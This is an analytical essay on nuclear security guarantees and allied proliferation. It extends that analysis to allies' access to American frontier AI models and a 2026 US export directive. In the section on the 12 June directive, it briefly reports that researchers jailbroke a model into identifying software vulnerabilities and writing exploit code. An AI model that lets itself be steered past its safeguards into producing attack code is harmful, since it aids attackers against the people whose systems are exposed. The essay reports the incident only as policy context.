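Nye (2022) calls the claim "too simplistic", and there are practical objections to it. Soviet warheads did not last long, and most of the industry that built and maintained them was in Russia. Ukrainian officials briefly studied what it would take to keep some strategic weapons and concluded that the country could not afford it. Budjeryn points out that the intercontinental missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, so they could have threatened Vladivostok but not Moscow. This objection does not apply to the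 bombers' cruise missiles, which worried Russian officers more.

CISAC points to the danger that Russia would have attacked Ukraine in 1994, when Ukraine had no Western support. A Russian first strike could have destroyed most of the nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and after any Ukrainian strike Russia would still have had enough weapons to devastate Ukraine.

If Ukraine had had a secure nuclear arsenal by 2022, Russia would probably not have tried to take Kyiv. An arsenal might have done less to protect Crimea, which Russian troops took with little fighting, because Ukraine could hardly have responded with a nuclear strike. Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukrainian troops from entering its Kursk region in 2024. But building a secure arsenal would have taken Ukraine several years, during which it would have been poor and isolated and Russia would have had good reason to strike first. Giving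 up the warheads in 1994 was therefore reasonable. The larger problem was that Ukraine disarmed without gaining an alliance, which no one was offering it.

### A protected minority

Singh directed the apartheid charge at states under a nuclear umbrella as well as at the five nuclear powers. He said that countries "from Vancouver to Vladivostok" enjoyed nuclear protection and that only Africa and southern Asia were left out. He greatly exaggerated how many countries were protected. Ukraine lay within that area and had joined NATO's Partnership for Peace in 1994, but the partnership did not commit NATO to defend Ukraine. Over 30 countries rely on the American umbrella, while the NPT has more than 180 non-nuclear parties, so roughly 150 have neither a bomb nor a guarantee. The smaller number strengthens Singh's argument, because protection has gone to a minority that includes many of the world's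 richest countries.

Nuclear sharing adds to the resentment. China, Russia and some countries in the Global South call it covert proliferation, because in a war American bombs would pass to the air forces of states that have promised never to receive them. Van Hooft replies that the hosts do not control the bombs in peacetime, and that requiring permission from both the American president and European leaders makes the bombs less likely to be used. He also calls the Chinese and Russian complaints self-serving. Russia's complaint has been harder to take seriously since Russia moved its own nuclear weapons to Belarus.

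States without protection have a better reason to complain, because they get nothing from the guarantees but still have to live with the arms race that the guarantees have helped cause. As van Hooft explains, the United States pursued missile defences and the ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces partly to make its guarantees believable. These policies have encouraged China and Russia to build new weapons. The guarantees have also made it hard for Washington to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

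In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans possessing nuclear weapons, hosting another country's, and encouraging anyone to use or threaten to use them. The Netherlands, which hosts American bombs, was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations and cast the only vote against. No NATO country has joined, nor have Japan and South Korea. Budjeryn calls the treaty an "insurgency" by non-nuclear states that think the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the NPT. An ally can reasonably answer that if it joined, it would lose the protection for which it gave up the bomb. But that protection also gives officially non-nuclear states an interest in keeping nuclear weapons in the world.

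Defenders of the guarantees also argue that unprotected states benefit from them indirectly. If American protection helped keep West Germany and Japan non-nuclear, it also made their neighbours safer. FAS's *Fighting Proliferation* argues that states with and without the bomb benefit from curbing accidental nuclear war and "catalytic" war, in which a smaller power's actions draw in the larger ones. De Gaulle's plan to use the French force as a "starter" shows that the danger of catalytic war was real. The argument is fairly convincing for most of the 150 unprotected states. Brazil, for example, has no nuclear-armed enemy, so it gives up little security under the treaty and benefits when other states do not build bombs.

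The compensation argument is much less convincing for a country that a nuclear power threatens directly. Ukraine benefited from Germany not having the bomb, but that did not help it against Russia. India had China on one border and, later, a nuclear-armed Pakistan on another, and Singh accused China of helping Pakistan build its weapons in violation of the NPT. The argument therefore answers the apartheid charge for the allies, but not for the few states that most needed protection. To extend its promise to them, a guarantor would have had to risk nuclear war for countries that were not its allies. Neither superpower would do that for India in 1967, and the United States would not do it for Ukraine in 1994.

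## How well the guarantees have worked across all the cases

A nuclear guarantee might keep an ally from building a bomb without making an attack on it any less likely, or it might deter an attack even though the guarantor would never have carried out its threat. Researchers can compare how often protected and unprotected states started weapons programmes or came under attack, but they cannot observe whether a guarantor would use nuclear weapons for an ally, because no attack on an ally has yet forced a guarantor to decide.

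### Did guarantees keep allies from building bombs?

Guarantees appear to have been better at keeping allies from building nuclear weapons than at keeping them from considering it. Lanoszka counts about 30 states that have at least considered getting nuclear weapons since 1945, and more than half of them had aligned themselves with the United States. Only three, China, North Korea and Romania, had defensive alliances with the Soviet Union. Five of 14 NATO allies had considered a bomb by the 1970s, compared with one of seven Warsaw Pact members. Among the NATO allies, however, only Britain and France built their own.

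Statistical studies that go beyond these counts are more favourable to guarantees. Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) combines a statistical comparison of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It concludes that guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. "Significantly" here means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the effect, which could be large or small. The South Korean case partly supports this conclusion, since Park turned to nuclear weapons after American troops began to leave, but his programme ended mainly because of American pressure and French reluctance.

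The quality of the promise also seems to matter. Neil Narang, a political scientist (not the Vipin Narang who worked on South Korea at the Pentagon), found that states in more precise and institutionalised alliances were less likely to pursue a bomb and spent less on defence. These results complicate US policy, because Washington now wants its allies to spend more. An ally that raises its defence budget because it has lost confidence in its guarantor may also reconsider forgoing nuclear weapons.

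More protection does not always reassure an ally. Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes the fear of abandonment, which a commitment reduces, from the fear of entrapment, in which the guarantor drags its ally into an unwanted war. A threatened state may therefore turn down some forms of protection, such as foreign nuclear weapons on its soil. Japan's third principle and Sukin's experiment in South Korea both fit this argument. In their introduction to the journal issue that included Bleek and Lorber's article, Gartzke and Kroenig also observe that nuclear policies often affect proliferation in unexpected ways.

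### Who gets a guarantee

All these studies face a selection problem, because guarantors mostly protected states with dangerous neighbours, and those states already had the strongest reasons to want a bomb. The table uses invented numbers to show how badly this can mislead. It gives the number of states in each group that start a weapons programme.

| | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened states | 8 of 20 (40%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
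| Safe states | 0 of 10 (0%) | 3 of 90 (3%) |
| All states | 8 of 30 (27%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

Among threatened states, the guarantee cuts the share that start programmes from 70% to 40%, and it also lowers the share among safe states. The bottom row combines both groups, and there protected states start programmes almost three times as often as unprotected ones, because most protected states are threatened and most unprotected states are not. Lanoszka's count of American allies that considered a bomb could hide a real benefit in the same way.

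The bias can also run in the other direction. Iceland, a NATO member with no army, was never going to build a bomb, so counting it as a success makes the guarantee look more effective than it is. Guarantors may also strengthen their promises because an ally has shown interest in nuclear weapons. Johnson made his promise to Satō two weeks after Satō had talked of a Japanese bomb, and the Washington Declaration followed Yoon's remarks about a South Korean one. If this pattern is common, strong promises will coincide with strong interest in nuclear weapons even if the promises work.

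A researcher can reduce the problem by comparing states that faced similar threats. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to get nuclear weapons. Willingness requires a grave threat that no reliable ally covers, and opportunity requires enough power relative to its adversaries. They classified each potential nuclear state by the threat it faced, its relative power and the protection it had. On this theory, Ukraine in 1994 may have been willing but was too weak compared with Russia to have the opportunity.

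An ally's reliability is hard to judge independently of the outcome, because once a state has built a bomb, researchers may conclude that its ally was not reliable enough. France, for example, built one despite having a treaty with the United States and American forces between itself and the Soviet army. Fixed coding rules guard against this circular reasoning, but no rule can measure a wish for status, which mattered in France, China and India. The number of cases is also small. Only about 30 states ever considered a bomb, and far fewer built one, so reclassifying a handful could change a result.

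### Easier to prevent than to stop

Lanoszka's main conclusion is that a guarantor can discourage interest in nuclear weapons more easily than it can end that interest once it has begun. An ally that starts a programme has usually lost faith in the guarantee already, so the guarantor has to restore the ally's confidence. Threatening to abandon the ally makes its fear worse. Lanoszka thinks economic and technological leverage works better, but only if the ally depends on the guarantor in those areas, as South Korea did in 1975 and France did not.

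Taiwan's history supports the view that a nuclear programme is hard to stop once it has begun, since American officials had to intervene repeatedly between 1976 and 1988. South Korea also continued to break inspection rules into the early 1980s. The evidence that programmes are easy to prevent is weaker, because a country that never started one may never have wanted one.

Nicholas Miller, who raised the question of America's reputation in his review of Gerzhoy's work, gives threats more credit. He argues that American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s taught other states to expect sanctions, which deterred them from starting nuclear weapons programs. Lanoszka objects that Washington applied this pressure quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, and that others may not have noticed. This objection is reasonable for the public but weaker for governments with nuclear industries,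 which would have heard about cancelled contracts from suppliers.

Lanoszka also argues that allies judge a guarantee by the conventional forces in their region more than by doctrine or even nuclear weapons stationed nearby. Troops can fight as well as serve as a tripwire, and everyone can see a large withdrawal. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist told the American ambassador that the way to prevent a Korean bomb was to give South Korea the same "nuclear umbrella policy" as Japan. The ambassador found this nonsensical, since South Korea already had a defense treaty with the United States and American nuclear weapons on its territory. Lanoszka attributes the scientist's request to Carter's plan to withdraw American ground troops. But the effects of the troop and nuclear withdrawals cannot be fully separated in this case, because Carter also planned to withdraw nuclear weapons along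 with the 2nd Infantry Division.

Benoît Pelopidas, whose work with Philippe questioned the strategic logic of the French force, also doubts extended deterrence itself. Rühle cites his 2015 chapter *The Nuclear Straitjacket* as research that treats it as largely a convenient political fiction. Several cases support this scepticism. Britain and France built bombs under American protection, Ukraine gave up its warheads without such protection, and Japanese voters would probably have rejected a bomb whatever the United States promised.

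Rühle, by contrast, thinks that the restraint of many wealthy states results from American extended deterrence, and that ending it could cause the largest wave of proliferation since the nuclear age began. This overstates the guarantee's role, since pressure, domestic politics and the vulnerability of crowded countries also mattered. But Pelopidas's scepticism goes too far if it means that guarantees made no difference. Advisers to Satō assumed American protection when they argued against a bomb, and Park began his programme as that protection weakened. A guarantee seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint, but it made restraint easier for undecided leaders.

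### Did guarantees deter attacks?

The best-known early study of this question is *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), by the American political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett. They collected 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third power, the defender, tried to prevent an attack. Deterrence succeeded in 31, or 57%. Close economic and military ties between the defender and the threatened state made success more likely, as did a favourable local balance of forces. A formal alliance and the defender's possession of nuclear weapons made little difference.

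This does not show that nuclear guarantees are useless, because many of the cases predate nuclear weapons. More importantly, the study looked only at crises, in which the attacker had already decided to challenge the defender. If an alliance deters nine potential attackers and a tenth goes ahead because it doubts the alliance, only the tenth appears in the data, and the alliance looks weak. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein later re-examined the 54 cases and rejected most of them as examples of deterrence, partly because it is hard to establish whether the supposed attacker ever intended to attack.

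Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, looked beyond crises to ask which states were attacked at all. They compared two ways of making a promise believable, both of which Schelling had recommended. A government can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, or it can sink costs in advance, for example by stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory. They used declassified documents and other historical sources to identify 23 foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000.

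*To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser's summary for the London School of Economics, reports that states with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to be attacked, and that alliances with nuclear powers deterred far better than other alliances. Hosting foreign nuclear weapons had no effect on the likelihood of attack. Fuhrmann and Sechser conclude that an offshore deterrent would protect allies just as well as bombs on their soil.

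The selection problem also affects this comparison, because guarantors tended to send weapons to their most exposed allies. West Germany and South Korea were in more danger than Portugal, so the weapons may have helped even if hosts were attacked as often as states without them. Many hosts also had a nuclear guarantee already, which left little for the weapons to add. And attacks are so rare that a comparison of 23 deployments could miss a modest effect. The finding about alliances is more reliable, because guarantors also formed alliances with endangered states, and those states still suffered fewer attacks. But a guarantee did not stop the small provocations that Santoro and Glosserman worried about, such as the North Korean commando raid on Park's residence in 1968.

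Fuhrmann and Sechser need not contradict Lanoszka, who thinks that allies want more than words, because the two tested nuclear weapons, not troops, and measured attacks by enemies rather than the confidence of allies. If Healey was right that reassurance is much harder than deterrence, a written promise could be enough to deter the Soviet Union but not to reassure West Germany. The United States seems to have applied the same reasoning to its spending. According to Creedon, it took ten years and spent about $10 billion to produce the B61-12, the modernised bomb that it now keeps in Europe. If Fuhrmann and Sechser are right, in Europe that money mostly bought reassurance.

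### Is the umbrella broken?

Extended deterrence received little attention in nuclear policy debates after the Cold War, as Brad Roberts notes in the preface to the Center for Global Security Research's *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). It was the subject of a public quarrel in the summer of 2026, when the American political scientists Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press published *The Broken Nuclear Umbrella* in *Foreign Affairs*. According to the Dickey Center's summary, *Lind/Press in Foreign Affairs* (2026), they warn that vulnerable countries may rush to build their own arsenals unless Washington reforms a decaying strategy.

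The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken*, a reply to Lind and Press, sets out most of their premises. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. During the Cold War, a Soviet conquest of Western Europe would have changed the global balance of power, so the United States had a large stake of its own in preventing it.
2. Russia today concentrates on its borders with eastern Europe and cares less about the global balance.
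3. North Korea's nuclear weapons are a regional problem, and Kim Jong-un wants to keep his regime in power more than he wants to conquer the South.
4. It therefore no longer makes sense for any American president, whoever holds the office, to fight a major nuclear war for distant allies in regional conflicts.
5. The guarantee is a "bluff", and Washington should prepare for what comes after it.

The first premise agrees with what American leaders said at the time. Kennedy told de Gaulle that losing Europe would mean certain defeat for the United States, and Schelling thought the commitment to West Germany would survive the end of the NATO treaty. The second and third premises are plausible, though they rest on judgements about the intentions of Putin and Kim. The argument is much harder to apply to China. According to Creedon, China's leaders want their country to be the pre-eminent global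 power by 2049, and it could have 1,500 nuclear weapons by the mid-2030s. A Chinese victory over Japan would shift the global balance about as much as a Soviet victory over West Germany would have.

Rühle objects to the step from the fourth premise to the fifth, arguing that Washington cannot be bluffing about an unconditional promise it never made. That answers the charge of bluffing but does little to reassure an ally deciding whether to build a bomb. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, Acton and Panda (2026) expect the credibility of American commitments and the political durability of the alliances to erode whatever Washington does. Their forecast supports Lind and Press's view that the guarantee is weakening, but it does not show that the guarantee is already worthless.

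### The alternatives

The two sides differ even more over what to do. For Europe, Lind and Press propose a "three-key system". In a crisis, France and Britain could release some of their air-delivered weapons to other allies, and the deterrent would be ready for use if any one of the American, British and French leaders approved. Rühle asks how likely France would be to launch nuclear weapons in a NATO conflict if the other two nuclear powers objected. He identifies a real weakness, since the scheme adds two decision-makers without giving either a stronger reason to risk their own country. But it has some value even if each leader is unlikely to act, because an attacker would have to worry about three leaders instead of one.

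For South Korea, Lind and Press suggest that Washington should agree to nuclear sharing if Seoul asks for it, and should help Seoul build its own weapons safely if it decides to. During the transition, the United States could temporarily station tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea and move its troops closer to the demilitarised zone. Rühle thinks this is incoherent. He asks why Seoul would want to share in a guarantee that Lind and Press themselves call broken, and notes that their plan for dismantling extended deterrence begins by strengthening it. The second objection is less damaging than it sounds, because a country building a bomb is most exposed just before it has one, and an American presence would make an attack in those years riskier even if the American commitment were in doubt.

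A more serious problem is the effect on allies that have not yet decided. The condition developed for France and Taiwan helps here. An ally forgoes the bomb if

(p − r)G + S ≥ N − C

where r is the chance that the guarantor would still defend it after it had built one. With the usual invented numbers (N = 80, C = 30, G = 60, S = 8), an ally that puts p at 70% and r at zero is just willing to forgo the bomb, because both sides equal 50. Now suppose that Washington offers help and protection to allies that build. If r rises to 50% and C falls to 10, the left side drops to 20 while the right side rises to 70. The ally now builds, although it trusts the guarantee as much as before.

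Lind and Press would have a good reply if p had already collapsed to, say, 20%. The left side would then be only 20 even without the offer, so the ally would build anyway and American help would only make the process less dangerous. Which remedy is better therefore depends on how much allies still trust Washington. If they mostly do, the offer would cause the spread of weapons that it was meant to manage.

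Other critics of the plan worry about what would happen after allies had armed. The Cipher Brief points out that each new arsenal would add another leader able to order a launch, an untested command system, and more room for accidents and misjudgement. Rühle expects mistrust among nuclear-armed European states to endanger the European Union. He also rules out a common EU bomb because Austria and Ireland have signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons. He dismisses a German professor's proposal for a "nuclear suitcase" that would rotate among the larger member states.

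### What Washington says now

American policy statements in 2026 give allies mixed evidence about how likely the United States is to defend them. The 2025 National Security Strategy mentions neither extended nuclear deterrence nor non-proliferation, according to The Cipher Brief. The Trump administration had also not issued a Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which every administration since 1994 had explained its nuclear policy.

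Commentators disagree about how the 2026 National Defense Strategy treats extended nuclear deterrence. Van Hooft reports that the strategy keeps it for NATO, Creedon finds a brief reference to it, and The Cipher Brief says the strategy does not mention it explicitly. The passages on burden-sharing help explain the disagreement. European allies are to take "primary responsibility for Europe's conventional defense", with more limited American support, which implies that the United States remains responsible for nuclear deterrence there. The strategy describes South Korea as capable of taking "primary responsibility for deterring North Korea", but omits the word "conventional". Creedon hopes that Seoul will not read this as an invitation to build nuclear weapons.

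Colby was clearer on 12 February, when he told NATO defence ministers: "We will continue to provide the U.S. extended nuclear deterrent." Lawfare notes that American officials have consistently denied any plan to change their nuclear commitments within NATO. The United States still takes part in the Nuclear Planning Group and, according to The Cipher Brief, keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Europe. It also plans to put a nuclear cruise missile on attack submarines by 2032, mainly for Asia.

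The same administration has damaged confidence in other ways. Van Hooft cites its verbal attacks on allies and, above all, its threat to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. It is hard to believe that a guarantor would risk its own cities for an ally whose territory it threatens. According to Lawfare, Washington also threatened to cut trade with Spain during a dispute over using Spanish bases for strikes on Iran. In August a senior Pentagon official pressed NATO allies to explain how they were taking over Europe's defence while Washington reviewed its forces there, according to CNA's *US sounds out NATO allies over Europe force review* (2026).

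Under Colby's division of labour, America would provide the nuclear weapons and Europe most of the conventional forces. Celeste Wallander, a former Pentagon official, described a weakness in this plan in Foreign Affairs in May. She agrees that Europeans should spend more, but argues that the United States must keep its long-range precision weapons on land, at sea and in the air, because Moscow fears these most and only Americans can provide them. Washington must also signal that it would join the fight without waiting to see whether the Europeans could hold. Otherwise Russia would gain escalation dominance, the ability to raise the level of fighting in ways its opponents could not match, and the American president might soon have to choose between defeat and nuclear war. *A hole in the nuclear umbrella* (Desmaele and Cooper, 2026) discusses a related option for Europe, conventional counterforce,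 which means non-nuclear strikes on an enemy's nuclear forces.

Wallander's argument is convincing because it follows from how the guarantee was supposed to work. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" needed American troops in the fighting from the start. If they stay out of the first phase, a president can calmly decide whether to enter a nuclear war, and no one expects a president to choose to do that for an ally. Rühle, who defends the guarantee, also expects it to last only while the United States keeps more than a token conventional presence in Europe and Asia. Lawfare found that actual shifts in American forces were still limited, so Colby's policy has not yet been tested.

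Allies have responded by asking for more protection. Creedon reports that some NATO members would like to host American nuclear bombs, and that Finland and Sweden have changed their positions on having nuclear weapons on their territory in wartime. Britain has returned to the mission of carrying American nuclear bombs, using its F-35s. One option Creedon lists for Asian allies is to pay for American nuclear modernisation in exchange for a firmer promise. An ally that did this would be giving money as well as forgoing nuclear weapons, so the guarantee would be more a purchase than compensation.

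### The cases compared

The form of a guarantee is a poor predictor of whether an ally built a bomb, and the ally's dependence on its guarantor is a better one. France and China could continue their weapons programs without their guarantors' help, while South Korea and Taiwan needed that help too much to risk losing it.

| Country | Form of guarantee | Main doubt | Pressure used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
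| West Germany | NATO treaty, American troops, nuclear sharing | Whether the Americans would stay and fight | Warnings about the alliance, with disputed effect | No bomb; signed the NPT in 1969 |
| Japan | 1960 treaty, private promise in 1965 | Whether protection would survive Chinese missiles able to reach America | Very little | No bomb, but high nuclear latency |
| South Korea | Treaty, American troops, nuclear weapons until 1991 | Troop withdrawals | Threats to loans and perhaps to the alliance | Stopped its programme between 1976 and 1982 |
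| Taiwan | Treaty until 1980 | American recognition of Beijing | Inspections, threats to nuclear supplies | Ended its programme in 1988 |
| France | NATO treaty | Whether a president would risk American cities | Refusal of nuclear help | Tested in 1960 and kept American protection |
| Britain | NATO treaty | Memory of fighting alone in 1940 | Dependence on American missiles | Tested in 1952 and kept American protection |
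| China | Soviet treaty of 1950 | Loss of freedom to act over Taiwan | Withdrawal of Soviet aid | Tested in 1964 |
| Soviet allies in Eastern Europe | Warsaw Pact, Soviet troops in most countries | No say in nuclear use | Soviet control of troops and reactor fuel | No bombs; Romania experimented with plutonium |
| North Korea | Soviet treaty of 1961, lapsed in 1996 | Soviet recognition of South Korea | Threats to oil, arms and reactors | Tested in 2006 |
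| India | None; UN resolution in 1968 | Vague promises, possible veto | Limited, mainly from Moscow | Tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| Ukraine | Security assurances in 1994 | No promise to defend it | Threat of isolation, alongside fuel and money | Gave up its warheads; Russia invaded in 2014 and 2022 |

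## Access to American AI models in place of building them

Allies refrained from building nuclear weapons more because they depended on the guarantor than because of how its promise was worded. Most American allies already depend on the United States in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of developing them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts five American companies' expected capital spending in 2026 at more than $700 billion, which no coalition of other countries could hope to match. A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that does not lead in frontier AI, such as Germany, Japan or South Korea. Such a state might settle for an access guarantee, a promise that it may use frontier AI developed elsewhere.

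Access is in one way better compensation than protection was, because an ally can use an AI model every day to write software or analyse data, whereas a nuclear guarantee gives it nothing to use from day to day. A country with access gets much of the economic benefit of AI without paying to develop it. But frontier AI is also a source of power, and a supplier can sell the economically useful capabilities while withholding those that would give the buyer that power. The American company Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it released one model in two versions, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards against helping cyberattackers, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations. The NPT similarly offers non-nuclear states reactors but not nuclear weapons.

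A promise of access to AI models is usually easy to believe because the company earns money by keeping it, whereas an American president who kept a nuclear promise might lose New York. But the access promise is also easy to break, since cutting off European customers for a few weeks would mean losing only some revenue and goodwill. In June 2026 allies found out how quickly Washington could cut off a model.

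### What access can mean

Most users have commercial access. They send requests over the internet to a model that stays on the company's computers, so the company can stop the service within hours. Some organisations also get a powerful model before its general release, to repair flaws in their software before attackers find them. This head start loses its value as other AI companies catch up. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes these cyber defenders from governments and independent evaluators, who want early access to test a model's dangers rather than to use it.

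Hosted computing would put the data centre on the ally's territory. That could keep sensitive data in the country and make computing capacity easier to reserve, but the AI company would still control the model, and American law would still apply to the company and often to the chips.

Custody of the model weights would give an ally the strongest assurance of continued access. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with its architecture they make up the whole working model. An ally with its own copy could keep running it through a cut-off, which is more than nuclear sharing provides. However, the company would have to worry about theft, and a copy without updates would fall behind newer models. In its announcements about its programme for cyber defenders, Anthropic offers use of a model and does not mention custody of the weights.

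### The directive of 12 June

That programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave it to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, all of them American, and to over 40 other organisations. According to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations at first.

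On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and most ran software on which a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The countries included France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but also India and Switzerland, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. India, which could not get a nuclear guarantee in 1967, was included in the programme's first expansion.

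Also on 2 June, the White House published an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, companies can voluntarily let the US government preview their most capable models before any other trusted partner does. The threshold for which models the order covers is classified, so outsiders cannot check the criteria.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent it a directive. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company needed a licence before any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately,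 so the company suspended both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, the company said it understood that the government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's later account, Amazon researchers had prompted the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but if its tests were right, the order kept Japanese and German users from a capability they could get from a Chinese model.

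The legal basis was also odd. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted all foreign nationals. It is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model, because the user never sees its weights or source code. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. On 18 June Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter from members of Congress asking about the order's basis and scope, and on 23 June a company challenged the order in court. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, as S&P Global (2026)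 reported.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named entities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and a set of American organisations regained access to the model. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing capacity for government testing.

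The order made no distinction between Japan and Russia, though nothing suggests that Washington meant to punish its allies. They may find this more worrying than a quarrel, because good relations would not have helped. They also had no time to object. Opponents of Carter's plan to withdraw troops from South Korea had two years, but the Commerce Department acted in an afternoon. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* notes that the department can withdraw access again when it sees fit.

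### What allies have been allowed since

Ordinary commercial access recovered quickly, but access to the more dangerous versions did not, and it still depends on both Anthropic and the American government. When NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, allies were frustrated with Washington, which had also limited the latest OpenAI model to a small group of approved American firms. Officials nevertheless expected the summit's closing statement to mention AI only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of NATO cyber policy, explained that allies avoid formal discussion of subjects on which they lack consensus. The dispute over AI access led to informal conversations on the sidelines of the summit, whereas a dispute about nuclear weapons had led to the creation of the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966.

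In August Anthropic offered business customers the results of Mythos 5 without access to the model. Customers could have it scan their own software and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but could not ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) adds that the company was still expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government". The scans may be nearly as good as the model for an ally that only wants to keep its hospitals and banks safe, but they would not satisfy one that wants its intelligence service to have what the American services have.

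The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September to test Mythos 5, although Anthropic had agreed in principle in June, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic also predicted in June that many rivals would have comparable models within six to 12 months. By that forecast, the three-month delay used up a quarter to a half of the head start. OpenAI gave ENISA its GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it on 3 September.

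The EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them on published legal terms, an advantage that no ally had in nuclear matters. Those powers became enforceable against the most capable models on 2 August, and the Commission said it would seek access if necessary. However, the law does not entitle European power companies to use the models.

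Britain had the opposite experience. Its AI Security Institute had tested earlier Anthropic models, but the company did not give it Mythos 5.1 before the launch on 1 September, although comparable American organisations had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American AI companies. Withholding one model does not establish a policy, however, and the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. On 9 September Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's government business, shared a stage with the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. She said that the company wanted the "five eye community", the intelligence partnership that includes Britain, to be able to use all its tools, according to FedScoop (2026). This stated goal is closer to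 a security assurance than to a guarantee.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a global crisis caused by AI, and weakens the evidence about the models. This is persuasive for testing, because more testers find more faults, but less so for use, because each new organisation with Mythos is another place from which someone could steal or misuse it.

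### Voice, national models and Chinese models

Allies have reacted much as they did to doubtful nuclear guarantees, though several are pursuing all their options at once. Some have asked for a say, as West Germany did in the 1960s. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" instead of having controls imposed on them. The EU sent a delegation to Washington to arrange a dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity.

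Others have followed France in wanting their own models. In Britain, BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and other companies announced that they would help design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission proposed a package on technological sovereignty that includes more infrastructure for frontier AI. RUSI thinks the June cut-off strengthened this push, but it was already under way. The EU had announced a €200 billion investment plan in February 2025, and two European companies, the arms maker Helsing and the AI developer Mistral, had an alliance in defence AI.

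De Gaulle had to argue from a hypothetical war, while European governments can now point to an actual event. But a second-rate national model is a worse purchase than a second-rate bomb. Forty French bombs could still frighten a much stronger enemy, whereas a model that lags behind the frontier competes with better ones every day, and its owner must keep paying to replace it.

An American offer of access would also have to compete with Chinese models that cost almost nothing to obtain. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, and anyone with suitable computers can download and adapt them. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and that Singapore's national programme builds on it. RUSI also reports that Huawei markets DeepSeek, another Chinese model, in Africa and Latin America. No government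 can switch off a copy already running on someone else's machines. Nuclear history has no close equivalent, though Romania did something similar when it turned to Canada for the reactors that Moscow had refused to supply.

The condition used for latency in the Japanese case shows how much this matters. Let *a* be the chance that American access continues when a state needs it, G the value of that access, and O the value of the open model that the state can fall back on. N is the value of a frontier model of its own and C the cost of building one. The state does not build if

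aG + (1 − a)O ≥ N − C

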